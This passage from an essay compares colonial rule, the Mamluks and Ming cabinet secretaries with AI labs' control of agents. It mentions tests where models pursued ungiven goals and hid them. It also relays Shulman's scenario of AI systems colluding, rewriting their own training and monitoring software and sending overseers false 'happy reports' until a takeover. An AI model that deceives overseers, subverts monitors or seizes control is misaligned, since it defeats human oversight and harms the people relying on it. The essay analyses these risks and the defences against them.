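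Rauba and colleagues argue that the theory applies anyway. They cite tests in which models pursued goals that nobody had given them and hid it from the people in charge, and they treat this as the economist's old problem of hidden information and conflicting aims. Their preferred tool is mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people who have private interests. In simplified form, what each participant gains is:

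payoff = value of the outcome to the participant + payment

In the theory, the person writing the rules decides which outcomes to allow and what to pay. A colonial official could estimate how much a headman valued the payment and the outcome. Payment may be worth nothing to an AI agent, and the lab may not know how the agent values the outcome. The lab can still limit outcomes, for example by refusing an agent access to a system, and it can still inspect the agent's work. The theory therefore describes the lab's problem well but offers only part of its usual solution.

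A lab avoids the kind of bribery that corrupted Guntur, because an AI inspector has no use for a share of the village's savings. For the same reason, the lab can't use material rewards, the surest method the British had for securing cooperation. I think this difference makes the lab's position harder if models develop strong goals of their own, and easier if they don't.

### Reassuring reports and training pressure

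Several of these differences bear on whether AI systems could combine against the people in charge of them. In Patel's 2023 podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, gives both sides of the argument.

Shulman points out that using one AI system to police others fails if every system would like to take over and all of them act at the same moment, because none is left to stop the rest. The agents would not need weapons or even a way out of the lab. The programs that train them, monitor them and look for deception all run on computers, and agents that broke into those computers could change the programs.

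Afterwards the staff would notice nothing wrong, because they would receive what Shulman calls "happy reports" from behind a "Potemkin village", a false front. People would go on building data centres, factories and robots that they thought they controlled, until one day they gave an order and nothing obeyed. The equivalent in Guntur would be a sheristadar who could also rewrite the accountant-general's books and choose the next inspector.

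Shulman also thinks such a conspiracy would be far harder to organise than any human one. Training keeps adjusting a model towards whatever its evaluators rate highly, so the plotters would have to do excellent work wherever people could judge it, including on plans for suppressing an AI rebellion. Developers could set up situations that tempt models to misbehave and penalise any that did. They could also reward a model for describing when a copy of it would lie or insert a hidden flaw into a program, and then test the description. Under that scheme, a plotter pretending to be loyal would score better by exposing the plot.

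Patel offered the example of a communist spy in the Manhattan Project, who did good scientific work while passing on secrets. Shulman replied that nobody adjusted the spy's brain after each day's work to make him more useful to the project. The spy cooperated only where it suited his own motives, and his supervisors could not change those motives.

Sleeman's informers show the risk of rewarding confessions. Shulman's proposal avoids this risk only if the developer rewards evidence that people can check, like the graves, rather than stories like the one about a secret religious order.

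Shulman thinks weaker supervisors have a chance because people can check more than they can do themselves. He imagines asking an AI system to break into an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, the staff know their defences failed, even if they can't follow how. Like the test works of the Famine Codes, this check doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

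Both arguments could be right at different times. Training pressure protects the staff while they control the training process and can recognise bad behaviour. The alarming scenario starts when they lose that control. Much depends on whether models become able to subvert the computers before the staff discover that the models would like to. Shulman therefore suggests using many smaller models on separate pieces of a problem rather than a few very capable ones, even though the work would go more slowly. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. Those odds are his own judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them.

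### Whose control?

Colonised people resisted because foreigners ruled them without their consent, and taxed, jailed and shot them. They usually gained control when Britain lost it: the women of south-eastern Nigeria got rid of the warrant chiefs, the Gujarat farmers got their land back, and India got its own government. Calling these events failures takes the colonial administrators' point of view. The word "control" implies a judgement about who should rule, so a comparison that uses it may also assume that the people at the top deserved obedience.

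*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense always belongs to a particular person or group, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. By 1947 the British administration had lost the ability to set goals for India, and Congress and the Muslim League had gained much of it.

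*A new control problem?* (2022), by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, questions the usual assumption in writing on AI risk that more control is better. Nyholm notes that self-control is usually good, while control over other people often isn't. He asks when complete control over robots and AI would be unambiguously good and when there would be something wrong with wanting it. Shulman, who wants strong safeguards, also thinks people should in time give AI systems moral consideration, and he rejects a future that indefinitely treats a class of intelligent beings as property.

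Colonial administrations can be compared with AI systems in structure without endorsing colonial rule. Matching accounts could conceal a fraud in Guntur whether or not the British had any right to Guntur's taxes, and the same weakness would affect a hospital or a charity. Understanding how a system of command works also helps people who want to end it, as well as those who want to keep it. Indian nationalists studied how British rule depended on Indian cooperation in order to end that rule.

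That reply is sound about the mechanisms, but it doesn't settle which events count as failures. The colonial government in Nigeria saw the Women's War as a breakdown of order, while the women saw it as the only complaint that had ever reached the top of the administration. A reader who takes the government's view will conclude that it needed better intelligence and more police, and will overlook that it had given its subjects no safe way to object.

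The objection bears on how an AI lab treats both its agents and the public. If AI agents have no interests that anyone can harm, their developer does them no wrong by directing them, and the moral difference from colonial rule is enormous. It is unsettled whether that will remain true of future models. The public are more like a colony's governed population than its workforce. A developer could control hundreds of thousands of agents perfectly, and so succeed by its own standard, without everyone else having agreed to what it did with the agents.

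### The Mamluks and the Ming secretaries

Other precedents point to different dangers, so anyone can pick the one that suits their argument. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, calls this objection "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other with its own favourite comparison. He used historical classes of event, such as new species and dangerous inventions, to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by 2070. His estimates ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them. He replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that setting them side by side shows which ones a conclusion depends on. Two cases from outside the European empires can be set beside the colonial comparison for this purpose.

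In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought perhaps a thousand boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. He housed them on an island in the Nile and had them trained for years as elite cavalry. Such soldiers were called Mamluks, from the Arabic for "owned". They converted to Islam and received their freedom when they finished training. Their sons, who were born free, could not normally join the corps, which kept the Mamluks from founding powerful families.

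Al-Salih died in 1249 during a French crusade, and his Mamluks helped defeat the crusaders and capture their king. His son and heir, Turanshah, then began replacing his father's men with his own followers. In May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. They and their successors ruled Egypt until 1517 and kept buying and training boys to replace themselves.

Colonial intermediaries already had families, land and a place in society when the British found them. The Mamluks were closer to a trained model, since their master had chosen them young, cut them off from other ties and taught them what he wanted them to know. Their loyalty to him did not pass to his heir, and they turned on the heir when he threatened to replace them. They also took over the training of new Mamluks. No Indian clerk or Nigerian chief ever controlled how his successors learned obedience, but AI agents that help to build the next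 model might.

The sultan could not rewrite his soldiers' motives or read a log of their conversations. The Mamluks wanted rank and estates, as soldiers elsewhere did. The sultan also lacked the outside troops that rescued the British in 1857, which may explain the different outcomes better than the training does. The case shows that careful training does not guarantee lasting loyalty, but it is not evidence of how well much more precise training would work.

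The Chinese case involves no violence. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chancellor, or chief minister, to hold all executive power himself. Niu (2026) explains in *The Chancellor Trap* that no single person could deal with the volume of reports from the provinces, so secretaries began to read each one and attach a slip with a proposed reply, which the emperor could approve or rewrite in red ink. He could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush, but to reject it he had to work through the whole matter again. Niu argues that the draft in effect became the decision, and quotes the official history of the dynasty: "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

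The sheristadar of Guntur had a similar power over what his superior signed, but he was also protecting a fraud. The Ming secretaries could be honest and still end up governing, because the emperor had too much to read. Niu sees the same danger when an AI system drafts a decision and a person signs it. A lab could end up in this position even if no agent lied or disobeyed, and tests for deception would find nothing wrong.

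Niu probably overstates how complete the transfer was. A later dynasty compiled the official history. Ming emperors often had palace eunuchs write the red-ink approvals, which gave the secretaries a rival. From the late 1580s the Wanli emperor left many reports unanswered and many offices empty for years, and the secretaries could not fill the posts without him. Drafts had force only when somebody approved them, so an emperor could still halt government business by refusing to sign. But he found it much harder to pursue a policy his secretaries had not drafted.
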